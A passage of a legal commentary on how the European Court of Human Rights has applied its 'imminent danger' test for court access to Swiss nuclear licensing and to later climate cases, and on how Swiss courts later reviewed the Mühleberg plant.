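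If nobody could have foreseen an accident, a Swiss judge could not have either, and a hearing would not have helped. The residents' case therefore depended on accidents that people had merely failed to foresee, where someone asking the right questions might have found the fault in time. They told the Court that adversarial proceedings were the appropriate way to find possible deficiencies "before it is too late".

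Litigation is also slow. The Beznau II residents applied to Strasbourg in June 1995 and got their judgment in April 2000. Any danger that was imminent when they applied would have led to an accident, or passed, long before then. If applicants must wait until a danger is imminent, a court that can't order urgent measures will often be too late to do much about it. Pettiti made the point more bluntly in 1997, when he asked whether local people first "have to be irradiated".

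The majority's best answer is that "imminent" did not require residents to predict when an accident would happen. The majority also referred to a "degree of probability" in § 40, so applicants could perhaps meet the test with an inspector's finding that a vital safety system had failed. But the Mühleberg residents who returned with evidence of known cracks inside the reactor also lost.

Half of the Commission thought that the Beznau II residents had produced such evidence. Liddy, Bratza and the thirteen members who joined them accepted the danger test and held that the Öko-Institut's report met it. According to the report, the reactor containment would fail very quickly if the pressure-limiting system did not work, and that system was badly designed. The fifteen also noted that the international inspectors of 1995 had criticised the plant's management, which the Federal Council had described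 favourably. Since nobody can realistically test a reactor's safety systems, the fifteen thought it especially important for the authorities to follow international standards, and the report suggested that the authorities had not.

This is substantial evidence of a serious and specific danger, but weaker evidence of an imminent one. The fifteen conceded that the national authorities rejected the report's conclusions, but said the report gave "strong support" to the residents' case. That seems closer to finding that the residents had an arguable claim than that an accident was near.

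The other fifteen members disagreed, and the Commission found no violation on the casting vote of its acting president, Geus. Two years earlier, Geus and four of the members who now voted with him had been among the sixteen who found a violation at Mühleberg. Gözübüyük and Nowicki had found no violation at Mühleberg but now found one. The Court's Mühleberg judgment came between the two votes and probably explains why the five changed their position. The tie is therefore weak evidence of whether the members thought the danger test was right, but it does show that experienced human rights lawyers could apply the same test to the same report and reach opposite results.

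### Who should weigh the expert evidence

The five judges who dissented in 2000 were more concerned with who had examined the proof than with the difficulty of proof, which they did not regard as "the fundamental issue". Under the principle of subsidiarity, national courts protect rights first and the Strasbourg Court steps in afterwards. No Swiss court had looked at the Beznau II licence, so the Strasbourg judges compared the technical reports themselves and in effect acted "as a court of first instance". The dissenters thought this reversed subsidiarity and let the Swiss Government be both judge and party. They agreed that it was prudent to avoid an actio popularis, but thought national courts were better placed to decide whether a particular appeal was one.

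The dissenters wanted a Swiss court to decide whether the link between the plant and the residents was close enough. But Article 6 required Switzerland to provide a court only if the link was close enough. Someone has to assess the link first, and if there is no national court, only the Strasbourg court can do it.

The dissenters could still answer that the first assessment should be light. The Strasbourg Court could ask only whether the residents had an arguable case that the plant endangered them, and leave the experts' dispute to a Swiss judge. The majority's standard of tenability in § 48 sounds similar, but the majority went on to weigh the reports itself.

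### Getting a hearing and winning the case

The Beznau II residents themselves objected that if they had to prove an accident was imminent just to have a court examine the licence, getting a hearing would be as hard as winning the case.

Swiss law arguably makes this objection stronger than the residents put it. Section 5 of the Nuclear Energy Act required the Federal Council to refuse a licence or attach conditions wherever this was necessary to protect people. It did not expressly require the danger to be imminent. A resident could therefore have been right that the plant needed better fire protection, and that the law required it, even if no accident was near. The Federal Council attached safety conditions to both licences, and the five dissenters counted the ten-year limit on the Beznau II licence as a partial success for the objectors. But to have a judge consider the same questions,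 the residents had to show an imminent danger, which on this reading was more than they would have had to prove to win the case.

The majority can answer in part that Article 6 protects a person's own rights, and that an authority can misapply a safety law without affecting any particular person's rights. A resident who complains of poor fire protection should therefore have to explain how it affects them personally. In *Zander* the neighbours could do this because the dump was next to their wells, and people in zone 1 could point to how close they lived to the reactor and to the tablets. This justifies requiring a personal connection, but it does not explain why the danger must also be imminent.

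### Nuclear policy and the conditions of a licence

Judge Foighel, the eighth dissenter in 1997, agreed with Pettiti in principle but wrote separately about the limits of judicial review. He regarded the choice to use nuclear energy and the decision to grant or renew a licence within the law as political matters outside Article 6. But he thought nothing in the Convention prevented a court from reviewing whether the government had kept to the law's conditions, and he understood the residents to be asking only for that review.

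Pettiti thought that only the original decision to use nuclear energy was political, and that courts could review licences, contracts and technical specifications. Foighel's view is more cautious and easier to reconcile with the majority's concern for democratic choice. Under it, a judge could find that a licence did not meet the statutory safety conditions, but could not refuse a lawful licence because nuclear power seemed unwise.

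The majority had already accepted much of Foighel's argument when it treated the licensing decision as the application of a statute. His argument is a better reply to Trechsel and the Swiss Government than to § 40, because a question can be suitable for a judge and still have too little to do with the applicant's own rights. The residents also made his argument harder to use by asking for the plants to be closed permanently and, at Beznau II, for a decision of principle on nuclear energy.

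Pettiti rejected the majority's finding that the licensing decision was "more akin to a judicial act" than to general policy, on the ground that the Federal Council is not a judicial body. His objection is odd because the majority was describing the decision rather than the Council, and its description helped the residents.

The five dissenters in 2000 argued briefly that public support for the nuclear programme, as shown in popular votes, did not make it pointless for a court to review a particular decision. This seems right, since a national vote on nuclear energy cannot settle whether the emergency cooling at one plant meets the legal standard.

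### Trust in governments

Pettiti also thought that relying on the executive alone was least appropriate in the field of nuclear power. He mentioned reasons of state and pressure from lobbyists, and recalled that several governments had issued untrue statements after incidents at power stations. He admitted that nobody had established such conduct in the Swiss case. The majority could also point out, as it did in 2000, that the Federal Council had relied on safety bodies independent of the operator. Those bodies gave some protection against a biased assessment, but they only advised, and the government decided on the objections itself.

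According to Pettiti, other European states allowed more review than Switzerland did. Belgium, France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Germany all had ways of reviewing such disputes, he said, and some appeals had led power stations in Austria to close or stopped the French Superphénix reactor from reopening. He argued that the Convention could not set a lower standard than these countries did. After the hearing, the Mühleberg residents sent the Court a new decision concerning Superphénix by the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court. The Swiss Government said that the French judges could review only whether the authorities had followed the correct procedure. Pettiti disagreed, saying that their powers extended to the merits.

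The majority answered the general point in 2000 by saying that Article 6 does not dictate any one scheme for regulating nuclear power. This is a fair reply in treaty law, because a practice can be common in Europe without the Convention requiring it. But the comparison weakens the fear that judicial review would take energy policy away from voters, since France allowed such review and continued to rely heavily on nuclear power.

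### What legal scholars made of the danger test

The sharpest academic criticism comes from Hilson (2009), in *Risk and the European Convention on Human Rights*. Hilson found that the Court usually wanted people to have information about risks so that they could make their own choices. It was much more restrictive where the public feared a risk more than scientific experts did, and nuclear radiation was the main example. Hilson concluded that in such cases the Court "rode roughshod over rights to judicial review". Hilson also drew on a 2001 article by DeMerieux, who found it hard to distinguish the Swiss cases from *Zander*, except that nuclear power is more a matter of high politics. Trechsel had made a similar point in defence of Switzerland.

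Hilson's main legal argument was that the danger test is out of line with the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on access to information, public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. Because the treaty came after the 1997 Mühleberg judgment, it is a better reason for changing the test than for saying that the Court misread the law at the time. Boyle (2007), in *Human Rights or Environmental Rights*, observed that European states had widely ratified the Convention and that it had significantly influenced the Strasbourg Court. Boyle also wrote that one role of human rights in environmental matters is to empower people by giving them access to information, courts and political processes. On that view, a hearing is worth having even if the court upholds the licence, which fits the dissenters' position better than the majority's.

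The majority can draw some support from the UK Human Rights Blog's *Public interest environmental litigation in Strasbourg* (2013), a post about an article by the law professor Riccardo Pavoni. The post described public-interest environmental cases as a poor fit for the Convention, because the Convention and its case law are concerned with victims of human rights abuses. This is a good reason to turn away most of the 28,000 people who objected to the Mühleberg licence, but it is less convincing for the ten who applied to Strasbourg, since the Court had unanimously accepted that they were victims.

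Other writers considered the test as part of the Court's larger and more favourable environmental record. Natalia Kobylarz, a senior lawyer at the Court's registry writing in a personal capacity, counted about 270 environmental rulings by the Court and the Commission since the 1960s. In a chapter of Anker and Olsen's *Sustainable Management of Natural Resources* (2018), she called the Court an underrated forum for environmental cases but criticised it for putting economic considerations before environmental harm. *What future for environmental and climate litigation?* lists the Mühleberg judgment among rulings that contrast with landmark judgments "ahead of their time".

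Human rights judges also assess uncertain dangers in cases about positive obligations, a state's duties to take steps to protect people. Bouhon's *Can Human Rights Judges Travel in Time* describes how judges identify the risk that the authorities knew or should have known about, decide whether it was high enough to require action, and then consider whether the authorities responded properly. In the Swiss cases, by contrast, the Court weighed the risk before any judge had examined the authorities' response.

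## The later view that highly probable harm can count

In April 2024, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights loosened the requirement of imminence in a climate case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen*. It held that a claim should not fail solely because the harm is not strictly imminent, if that harm is real and highly probable. The Court was writing about climate change and has not overruled its two Swiss nuclear judgments. In the climate judgment, it cited one of them, the Mühleberg case, when it rejected the complaints of four elderly women.

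### Hypothetical harms and certain ones

After 2000 the Court continued to decide whether disputes about mines, waste sites and nuclear plants fell under Article 6. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* it sorted those rulings into two groups (§§ 606-607). Article 6 had applied where the effects on applicants' rights were "immediate and certain", but not where applicants had complained of "a hypothetical environmental impact".

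The Court grouped three rulings with the Swiss nuclear cases. *Folkman* (2006) concerned the Temelín nuclear plant in the Czech Republic, *Zapletal* (2010) was another Czech case, and *Ivan Atanasov* (2010) concerned a Bulgarian plan to cover the waste pond of an old mine with sewage sludge. In the Court's view, none of these applicants had shown a specific effect on their own rights.

Successful applicants could usually point to something more definite. In *Taşkın* (2004), people living near a Turkish gold mine that used cyanide had already won a judgment against its permit in the Turkish courts. In *L'Erablière* (2009), a Belgian association opposed expanding a landfill near its members' homes. In *Gorraiz Lizarraga* (2004), a Spanish case about a dam, the Court accepted that an association was complaining of a "direct and specific threat" to its members' property and way of life.

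*Association Burestop 55 and Others v. France* (2021) fits the description less well. French law required a public agency to publish information about how it managed radioactive waste. An environmental organisation wanted to contest the accuracy of that information, but the French courts denied it standing, and the Court found a breach of Article 6. Because the dispute was about the information, a judge could settle it without estimating how dangerous the waste was. The Court later confirmed that rights to information and public participation can count as civil rights under Article 6 if domestic law recognises them (*KlimaSeniorinnen*, § 610). A challenge to what the authorities have disclosed may therefore be easier to bring than a challenge to the danger itself.

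The applicants in *Zander*, the Swedish case about wells near a refuse dump, also succeeded, although the licensing board had thought pollution unlikely. The phrase "immediate and certain" therefore makes the rulings sound more consistent than they were. The Court seems to have required that the dispute definitely affect the applicant's legal position, but to have been less consistent about how likely the physical harm had to be.

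The Court accepted potential dangers more readily under Article 8, which protects private life and the home. In *Hardy and Maile* (2012), a British case about liquefied gas terminals, it held that Article 8 applied because residents could be exposed to the terminals' dangerous effects. Seemingly, a resident could then rely on Article 8 because of a possible accident, but still had to show an imminent danger to have a right to a court hearing under Article 6.

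### What the Swiss women asked for

KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, with an average age of 73. As Wewerinke-Singh (2025) recounted in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, it petitioned the Swiss Government in November 2016 for deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It argued that climate change harms older women in particular, above all through heatwaves. When the petition failed, the association and four of its members, all aged 75 or over, went to court. They lost in 2018 and again in 2020 before the Federal Court, which regarded their action as an actio popularis and thought the four women were not affected intensely enough. The Federal Court did not decide whether the association could sue.

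The women argued in Strasbourg that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, in breach of Articles 2 and 8, and that no court had properly examined their case, in breach of Article 6. The Court found violations of Articles 6 and 8, but only on the association's complaint. It did not decide whether Article 2, the right to life, applied.

The Swiss Government answered the Article 6 complaint with the argument that had won it the nuclear cases. It said that the women had not shown a serious and imminent threat and that the measures they wanted would not immediately reduce Swiss emissions, so neither the threat nor the remedy was probable enough to make the dispute directly decisive (§ 584). It added that the women really wanted a stricter law.

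The Court largely agreed with that last point. Article 6 does not entitle anyone to a court that can override legislation or make Parliament legislate, so most of the women's requests fell outside the Article (§§ 609, 615). Their remaining complaint was that the authorities were not carrying out measures needed to reach the 20% cut in emissions that Swiss law already required. This distinction is close to the one Judge Foighel drew in 1997 between nuclear policy and compliance with the licensing law.

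### High probability in place of imminence

The Court said that climate change gave it no reason to revise its case law on Article 6 but would affect how it applied that case law (§ 608). It observed in § 613 that most earlier environmental disputes had concerned the permit for a particular facility. If a harmful operation can start or continue only with the permit, the outcome of the dispute will often be directly decisive for the people affected. The Court cited *Zander* as an example and the two Swiss nuclear cases as contrasts.

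The nuclear residents were disputing exactly the kind of permit that § 613 discusses, but § 613 does not help them prove that the operation was dangerous to them, which is where they had failed. The Court was assuming that the operation was harmful and that the applicants were victims of it. A permit dispute only makes the remedy simple, because refusing the permit stops the operation.

The more important change is in § 614, where the Court said that applying the notion of imminent danger requires considering the special nature of climate risks, including how severe and irreversible the harm could be. When a future harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the authorities take adequate action, the lack of strict imminence should not by itself mean that a court's decision would make no difference. The Court thought a stricter approach would unduly limit access to a court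 for many of the most serious climate risks.

The Mühleberg judgment left unclear whether an imminent danger had to be near in time or likely. Paragraph 614 separates the two ideas, and a high enough probability can now make up for distance in time, at least for climate change. This is a real concession to people who want to prevent a slow and predictable harm.

It is much less helpful to anyone who fears an unlikely accident. The Swiss inspectorate put the probability of earthquake damage to the Mühleberg reactor at no more than 10 in a million per year, or about 1 in 2,500 over forty years. The residents thought the risk was higher, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to reach even odds over that period. The words about corrective action do not help them either. If the authorities do nothing more about emissions, serious warming is close to certain, whereas a reactor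 that never gets its safety improvements will still probably run without a major accident.

The Court treated severity as a reason not to insist on strict imminence, but in the next sentence it still asked for high probability. One could read its reference to severity and irreversibility as a sign that a grave enough harm can also make up for a low probability, as Judge Pettiti had apparently assumed in 1997, but that goes further than the Court did.

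The Court similarly adjusted its separate test for Article 2. It had taken an "imminent" risk to life to mean one that is close both physically and in time (§ 512). For climate change, it was prepared to accept a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life with an element of such closeness (§ 513). It never applied this version of the test to the women because it decided the case under Article 8.

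### Why the association won and the four women lost

For the association, the Court also relaxed the requirement that the outcome be directly decisive. Because climate disputes have a collective side, the association only had to seek "a form of correction" of the authorities' actions or omissions that affected its members' civil rights (§ 622). It did not have to show that a judgment would make any particular member safer.

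Article 6 therefore applied, and Switzerland had breached it. The Swiss courts had not engaged seriously with the association's claim. They had not considered compelling scientific evidence or examined whether the association had standing, and the association had no other legal avenue. As in the nuclear cases, this part of the judgment concerned the right to have a court hear the claim. The Court found Swiss climate policy inadequate under Article 8, not Article 6.

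The Court held the four women to a standard much closer to the old one. In § 624 it found that carrying out the existing Swiss measures "alone" would not have had "sufficiently imminent and certain effects" on their individual rights. It called the connection tenuous and the consequences remote, and referred to the Mühleberg judgment.

Paragraph 624 looks like a retreat from § 614, because it mentions imminence again and adds certainty. The two can be reconciled if § 614 is mainly about when the harm will arrive and § 624 about how much the requested measures would help. In the Mühleberg case the Court never had to consider the remedy separately from the danger, but here it came close to doing so. Heatwaves were a real threat to older women, but Swiss emission cuts alone would hardly change the heatwaves that any one of them would face.

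But the same is true of everyone in Switzerland, and of nearly any measure one country could take. If the remedy must be certain to affect the applicant personally, it is hard to see how an individual could ever use Article 6 to challenge a failure to cut emissions. Someone who wants a reactor closed could meet this requirement more easily.

### Who may bring a climate case

The Court also relied on its finding under Article 8 that the four women were not victims. It had devised a new test for victim status because climate change affects everybody to some degree, and its usual approach might have allowed almost anyone to apply (§§ 483-485).

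An individual must now show a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change. The person must also have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate (§ 487). The Court called this threshold "especially high". To apply it, the Court considers matters such as how near and how probable the effects are, what they do to the applicant's health, and whether the risk is local or general (§ 488).

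The four women had strong evidence that heatwaves increase illness and death among older women, but belonging to that vulnerable group was not enough to give any of them victim status. Three supplied medical records and described their difficulties in hot weather. The Court accepted that heatwaves affected their quality of life, but found no critical medical condition that they could not manage with the adaptation measures available in Switzerland or reasonable personal precautions (§ 533). The fourth had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

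Associations face a different test (§ 502). An association must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there. Its purposes must include defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people, and it must be genuinely qualified to act for, and representative of, the people whom climate change specifically threatens. None of these people has to meet the threshold for individuals. The Court's reasons were that climate cases are complicated and expensive, and that the people who stand to suffer most are poorly represented in current politics.

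### One dispute, two answers

Judge Eicke, who dissented from the finding on Article 8, would have dealt with the four women's access to a court first. A party to the domestic proceedings is normally a victim under Article 6, and the majority itself cited the Mühleberg judgment for this rule (§ 590). Switzerland had not disputed that the women were victims for this purpose. Eicke thought the majority had created a problem for itself by starting with Article 8 and its new test of victim status, because it then had to fit Article 6 around that test.

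He also pointed to § 618, where the majority found a "direct and sufficient link" between the association's dispute and its members' rights. If that link existed, the members were the real victims. Lumerding and Maurer made a similar criticism in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026), where they found it hard to reconcile the link with the conclusion that the dispute was decisive for the association but not for its members.

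Lumerding and Maurer did not accept that the high threshold was necessary to prevent an actio popularis. In their view, a claim is an actio popularis when the applicant is not personally affected, regardless of how many others are. They suspected that the Court, which allocated 31,800 applications to its judges in 2025, was more worried about its caseload. They also warned that individuals could have no route to Strasbourg in countries where governments restrict or dissolve environmental associations. Their argument would help a reactor's neighbours too, because the number of people an accident could harm would not count against a neighbour who could show a personal danger.

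Eicke, by contrast, objected that giving the association standing created the actio popularis the majority said it was avoiding, since associations could now act for people who were neither their members nor victims.

Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, defended the arrangement in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He argued that many legal systems allow class actions over harm spread across a large group, and that judicial policy can properly influence rules on standing as long as people have another way to obtain redress. He saw the association's standing as making up for the strict test for individuals. Pavli also urged national courts to give associations similar standing, because otherwise Strasbourg would become a court of first instance on difficult scientific questions. The five dissenters in the Beznau II case had objected that the majority was taking on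 that role.

There may be a better justification for the split than the one the Court gave. Among 2,000 older women, heatwaves are almost certain to seriously harm some, even if none of the women can prove that she will be one of them. An association can therefore show a highly probable harm where an individual member cannot. This reasoning does not apply to a nuclear plant, because a major accident would endanger most of the neighbours together and very probably will not happen. Two thousand residents of zone 1 would have no better evidence that an accident was likely than a single resident would.

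### Norway's licences to look for oil

The Court returned to licensing in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025). In 2016 Norway had granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six young people complained that the authorities had not properly assessed the effects on the climate. The Norwegian courts had heard and rejected the two associations' challenge, so the main issue was whether the licensing procedure satisfied Article 8, and the applicants did not rely on Article 6.

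The parties disagreed about whether the licences were closely enough linked to any harm. An exploration licence does not permit production, and in Norway it generally takes ten to fifteen years to start production in a new area. The companies had also since given up all ten licences. The Court nevertheless found the link close enough in *Greenpeace Nordic* (§§ 294-299), because exploration is a legal and practical precondition for extracting oil in Norway, and the need for further permits did not break the chain of causation. Giving up the licences made no difference, because the duty to inform people about risks exists to prevent harm and applies whether or not harm follows.

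The Court found a licence to look for oil closely enough linked to future harm, but not a licence to run a reactor five kilometres from someone's home. Probability explains some of the difference, since burning oil reliably adds to warming and running a reactor seldom leads to an accident. The Court was also asking a different question in the oil case, where it considered the link between the licensing and harm to people in general. It then rejected the complaints of all six individuals because they had not shown that they were severely affected themselves. Three of them were Sámi, whose traditional way of life depends on a stable climate, but the Court could not conclude that their personal hardship was of high intensity. Most of the six described effects on their mental health or life choices, such as climate anxiety, without providing medical certificates.

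The associations did have standing, including Greenpeace Nordic, which has supporters and donors but no members. The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *ECtHR finds no violation in climate case against Norway* concludes that an association does not have to be member-based to have standing.

The Court then set out what a state must do before it authorises an activity that could expose people to serious effects of climate change (§§ 318-319). The state must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For petroleum production, the assessment must at least quantify the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the oil and gas abroad. The state must check whether the project is compatible with its duties under national and international law to act against climate change. It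 must also consult an informed public while all the options are still open.

Norway had not done all of this before granting the ten licences, and the Court agreed that the process had not been "fully comprehensive" (§ 330). Norway still won because the licences were only the middle stage of three. Before anyone could extract oil, the authorities would have to approve a plan for development and operation, and an exploration licence gave a company no legitimate expectation of approval. The Court was satisfied that a full assessment and a public consultation would take place at that stage, and that associations could challenge the project in time.

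This required some trust, because the ministry had apparently approved several earlier projects without assessing the emissions from burning their oil and gas. The Court relied on three safeguards. The Norwegian Supreme Court had said that the constitution obliged the authorities to refuse a plan if climate considerations at the time required it. The court of the European Free Trade Association had ruled that national courts must remove the unlawful consequences of an incomplete assessment, and the Government had given an official assurance about future plans. Lumerding and Maurer found the result hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on early assessment, since Norway could postpone decisive questions until after it had made its main political and economic commitments.

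Even so, under *Greenpeace Nordic*, unlike the Swiss nuclear cases, an association can argue, without first proving that a danger is imminent, that the state must examine it before licensing the activity. The association gains an assessment and a chance to contest it, but the state may still approve the project afterwards.

### A stricter turn in Austria?

The Court gave five climate rulings in 2025 and reached the merits only in *Greenpeace Nordic* (Flora Hausammann, *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025*, Columbia Law School, 2026). Two of the others were on applications against Italy and about thirty other states. The Court held that a state's emissions do not bring people living abroad within its jurisdiction, so the applicants could not bring Convention claims against countries where they did not live. *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (Peters, 2026) attributed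 the growing number of inadmissible climate cases largely to the restrictive test for victim status.

The last ruling of the year was *Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025). Three individuals and Global 2000, an environmental association, had asked an Austrian minister to use the Trade Act to ban the sale of fossil fuels from fixed future dates. She replied that the Act gave her no such power, and the Austrian courts agreed. The applicants relied on Articles 2 and 8 in Strasbourg, and the Court declared the whole application inadmissible.

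The individual applicants failed mainly for lack of evidence. One, born in 1940, said that he had heart disease and had suffered a heart attack, but sent the Court nothing to prove it. The Court did not decide whether Global 2000 had standing, because the association's complaint failed anyway. Article 8 does not guarantee "a right to a particular mitigation measure" from an authority of the applicant's choice (§ 33). Global 2000 had also not explained what was wrong with Austria's climate framework as a whole, or shown that it had tried any other remedy.

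Lumerding and Maurer saw signs of a stricter approach to associations, since the Court questioned whether Global 2000 was representative even though, unlike Greenpeace Nordic, it has members. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) argued instead that the Court had demanded no more than in earlier cases. This second reading seems more convincing because Global 2000 had not given the Court its statutes or detailed information about its membership, so the doubts may reflect gaps in its application more than a new rule. A safer lesson is that what applicants ask for matters. The Austrian applicants, like the Swiss residents who wanted their reactors closed, asked for one drastic measure, whereas the Norwegian associations challenged how the state had reached its decision and got considerably further.

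In February 2026, four more climate applications were pending, according to Columbia Law School. The most useful for testing the threshold is *Müllner v. Austria*, which the Court has given priority. The applicant has a form of multiple sclerosis that gets worse in hot weather. If the Court rejects even this applicant, it would be fair to doubt whether any individual can meet the threshold. By June 2026, as Pavli noted, the Court had not delivered a second judgment on the merits of a country's climate obligations.

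### The test today, and how far § 614 reaches

The 1997 danger test, including its requirement of imminence, still applies when a person asks a court to examine the licence of a dangerous facility. In a climate case, highly probable harm can count even if it is some way off, but an individual must also be severely exposed and show that the requested measures would make a sufficiently certain difference to them. A representative association can avoid most of these difficulties by asking a court to correct the authorities' failure to carry out existing law.

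Paragraph 614 probably applies only to climate change. The Court tied it to the specific nature of climate risks and said in the same part of the judgment that it was not revising its case law on Article 6. The Court also restated both nuclear judgments without criticism. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, it called the 2024 judgment "a new and special regime" for protecting people from climate change (§ 364).

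The Court has already refused to extend another part of that regime in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), which concerned the dumping of hazardous waste in the Campania region. Blackstone Chambers, some of whose barristers took part in the case, reported that the Court confined the broader standing of associations to climate change. Wewerinke-Singh noted critics' objection that other pollution can also be global and last for generations. The Court also accepted as victims only people who lived in areas that the authorities had officially designated as polluted. The European Commission of Human Rights had used the Swiss emergency-planning map in a similar way.

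Still, *Cannavacciuolo* does not settle the matter. The Court explained its refusal by citing climate change as a common concern of humankind and the need to share burdens between generations. Those are reasons for letting associations speak for others, but they have little to do with whether a harm must be imminent. The reasons in § 614 are more general, because any harm can be severe, irreversible and highly probable without being close in time. It would be odd to deny a hearing to someone who could prove such a harm merely because it came from a chemical plant or an AI system.

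It is therefore arguable that § 614 extends to other kinds of risk, but that would be new law. *Greenpeace Nordic* and *Fliegenschnee* were not decided on Article 6, so neither shows how the Court would apply § 614 to such risks. An applicant who persuaded the Court to extend it would still have to prove that the harm was highly probable, which the Swiss residents could not have done.

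## How national courts have handled the same kind of risk

The Convention sets only a minimum, so a state may open its courts to more people than Article 6 requires. Switzerland won all three nuclear cases in Strasbourg but changed its law within a few years of the last one. In Germany, people living near nuclear plants have been able to sue since the 1970s. In the United States, federal judges are strict about harms that may never happen, but people living near a reactor can ask for a hearing under the licensing statute. These countries offer the best available test of the dissenters' claim that national judges can handle disputes over remote nuclear dangers.

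### The Mühleberg residents get their hearing

Switzerland's new Nuclear Energy Act took effect on 1 February 2005. It has a ministry, rather than the Federal Council, grant operating licences. Objectors can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Court. An operator that meets the statutory conditions is still entitled to its licence.

In January 2005 BKW, the company that ran Mühleberg, asked the government to remove the 2012 end date from its licence. About 1,900 people objected, compared with 28,000 in 1991. The ministry rejected their objections in December 2009 and removed the date. Ursula Balmer-Schafroth, the first-named applicant in Strasbourg, then appealed with about a hundred others. Judges heard the appeal in public on 13 December 2011, nearly nineteen years after the Federal Council had dismissed the original objections.

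The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) largely agreed with them in its judgment of 1 March 2012. According to its press release, *KKW Mühleberg* (2012), the plant could run only until the middle of 2013 because three safety questions were still open: the casing inside the reactor was cracked, the inspectorate had not finished assessing the plant's safety in an earthquake, and the plant had no source of cooling water other than the river Aare. If BKW wanted to run the plant for longer, it would have to submit a comprehensive maintenance plan, including the investment needed. The cracks were the known defect that the Strasbourg Court had not discussed in its 2001 decision.

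### Why the Federal Court reversed the ruling

BKW and the ministry appealed, and on 28 March 2013, thirteen months after the victory, the Federal Court (Bundesgericht) overturned the time limit. Mühleberg then had a licence with no end date for the first time. The court's judgment, *2C_347/2012; 2C_357/2012* (2013), is mostly about who should decide technical questions.

The Act assigns safety checks to the nuclear inspectorate. Since 2009 the inspectorate has been independent of the ministry, which no longer has comparable expertise. The Federal Court held that the ministry and the courts should depart from the inspectorate's assessment only for good reasons. Judges should not make energy policy or take over the regulator's role. They should add restrictions the regulator has not requested only if the law clearly requires them, no further technical inquiry is needed and only one solution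 would be lawful.

The Federal Court also separated licensing from supervision. Safety standards rise and plants age, so a regulator will always have open questions about a reactor. If these were enough to limit a licence, no plant could have an unlimited one. The inspectorate should normally deal with such questions by ordering improvements within a reasonable time. The ministry must withdraw the licence if the operator fails to comply or the plant no longer meets the conditions for a licence.

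The judges applied two levels of protection to low-probability risks. An operator must take every measure that experience and the state of science and technology make necessary, whatever the cost. Beyond that, it must reduce the danger only as far as is reasonable. The law does not require zero risk, which only a ban on nuclear power could achieve. For an existing plant, the rules allowed a calculated chance of reactor core damage of up to 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1 in 250 over forty years.

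BKW had put the chance of a core meltdown at Mühleberg at about 12 in a million per year and attributed 40% of that risk to earthquakes. The inspectorate was not convinced by the earthquake calculation and had ordered a new one. The Federal Court replied that even if the earthquake risk were ten times higher, the total would be 55 in a million, still below the limit of 100. A study that the residents themselves had submitted gave about 25 in a million.

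The Federal Court sharply criticized the lower court's handling of evidence and called its conclusion arbitrary. The lower court had relied on an opinion by the inspection body TÜV Nord, which doubted whether the rods reinforcing the cracked casing would hold. But TÜV Nord had expressed that doubt about a hypothetical case in which the welds had cracked right through. In the casing's actual condition, the rods were only an extra precaution.

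The other mistake concerned a dam upstream of the plant. The lower court wrote that the dam had a 1 in 15 chance of surviving an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years, but the report it cited put the chance at 14 in 15. With the correct figure, the probability of such an earthquake breaking the dam is about 7 in a million per year, too low for the operator to have to prove that the plant could withstand the flood. The wrong figure gives about 93 in a million, which is also below the threshold of 100 in a million, so by this method of calculation the error may not have mattered.

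A source of cooling water was indeed missing, and the inspectorate had already told BKW to provide one. The Federal Court concluded from this that supervision was working.

The residents had to pay 50,000 francs in court fees and another 50,000 to BKW. They also lost on a more general point, because the Federal Court narrowed the review that lower courts could conduct. The annotation *Aufhebung der Befristung der Betriebsbewilligung für das Kernkraftwerk Mühleberg* (2014) argues that the Federal Court cut back the lower court's powers against the wording of the statute, while itself reviewing the exercise of discretion, which the statute does not provide for.

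The Federal Court referred only briefly to the Strasbourg litigation, noting that the European Court of Human Rights had found Article 6 inapplicable in a similar case in 2001. It left open whether Article 6 applied because the residents had already had a public hearing, and the danger test did not affect the result.

### Challenging the regulator over a rare flood

The 2013 judgment left most safety questions to the inspectorate, so neighbours needed to know whether they could take the inspectorate to court. An early case suggested that they could. In March 2011, ten days after the Fukushima accident began, 113 people asked the ministry to withdraw Mühleberg's licence, and the ministry refused to consider the request. The Federal Administrative Court ordered the ministry to consider it, and in May 2013 the Bundesgericht (2013) declined to hear the ministry's appeal. The ministry had not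 disputed the residents' right to make the request.

The main ruling is the Bundesgericht's *2C_255/2013* of 11 April 2014 (BGE 140 II 315). After Fukushima, the inspectorate had told BKW to prove that Mühleberg could withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years. It accepted BKW's proof, which relied partly on mobile pumps to supply cooling water if debris blocked the intake. Two residents, at least one of them from zone 1, thought this broke basic safety rules. They asked for a formal decision, which they could have challenged in court. The inspectorate refused because, in its view, the residents were not sufficiently affected.

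Before the Federal Court, the inspectorate used an argument much like the Strasbourg majority's. It said that only dangers of a certain size and probability, not purely theoretical ones, could entitle someone to a decision. It added that a flood of this size was extremely rare and that almost certainly no one would then need the pumps.

The Federal Court rejected this and decided for the residents. It held that the right to complain about a nuclear plant depends on the harm the plant could do and on who would be particularly exposed to it. The likelihood of an accident does not matter at this stage. The law requires the regulator to guard against even unlikely accidents because the possible damage is so great. The judges reasoned that setting a higher threshold for going to court would make no sense, because the rules on preventing accidents would then largely escape judicial control.

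This resembles the Beznau II residents' objection in Strasbourg that getting a hearing should not be as hard as winning the case. The Federal Court accepted the argument under Swiss law. It did not discuss the danger test, but it cited later Strasbourg judgments on Article 8, including *Hardy and Maile*, to show that states must act before an accident.

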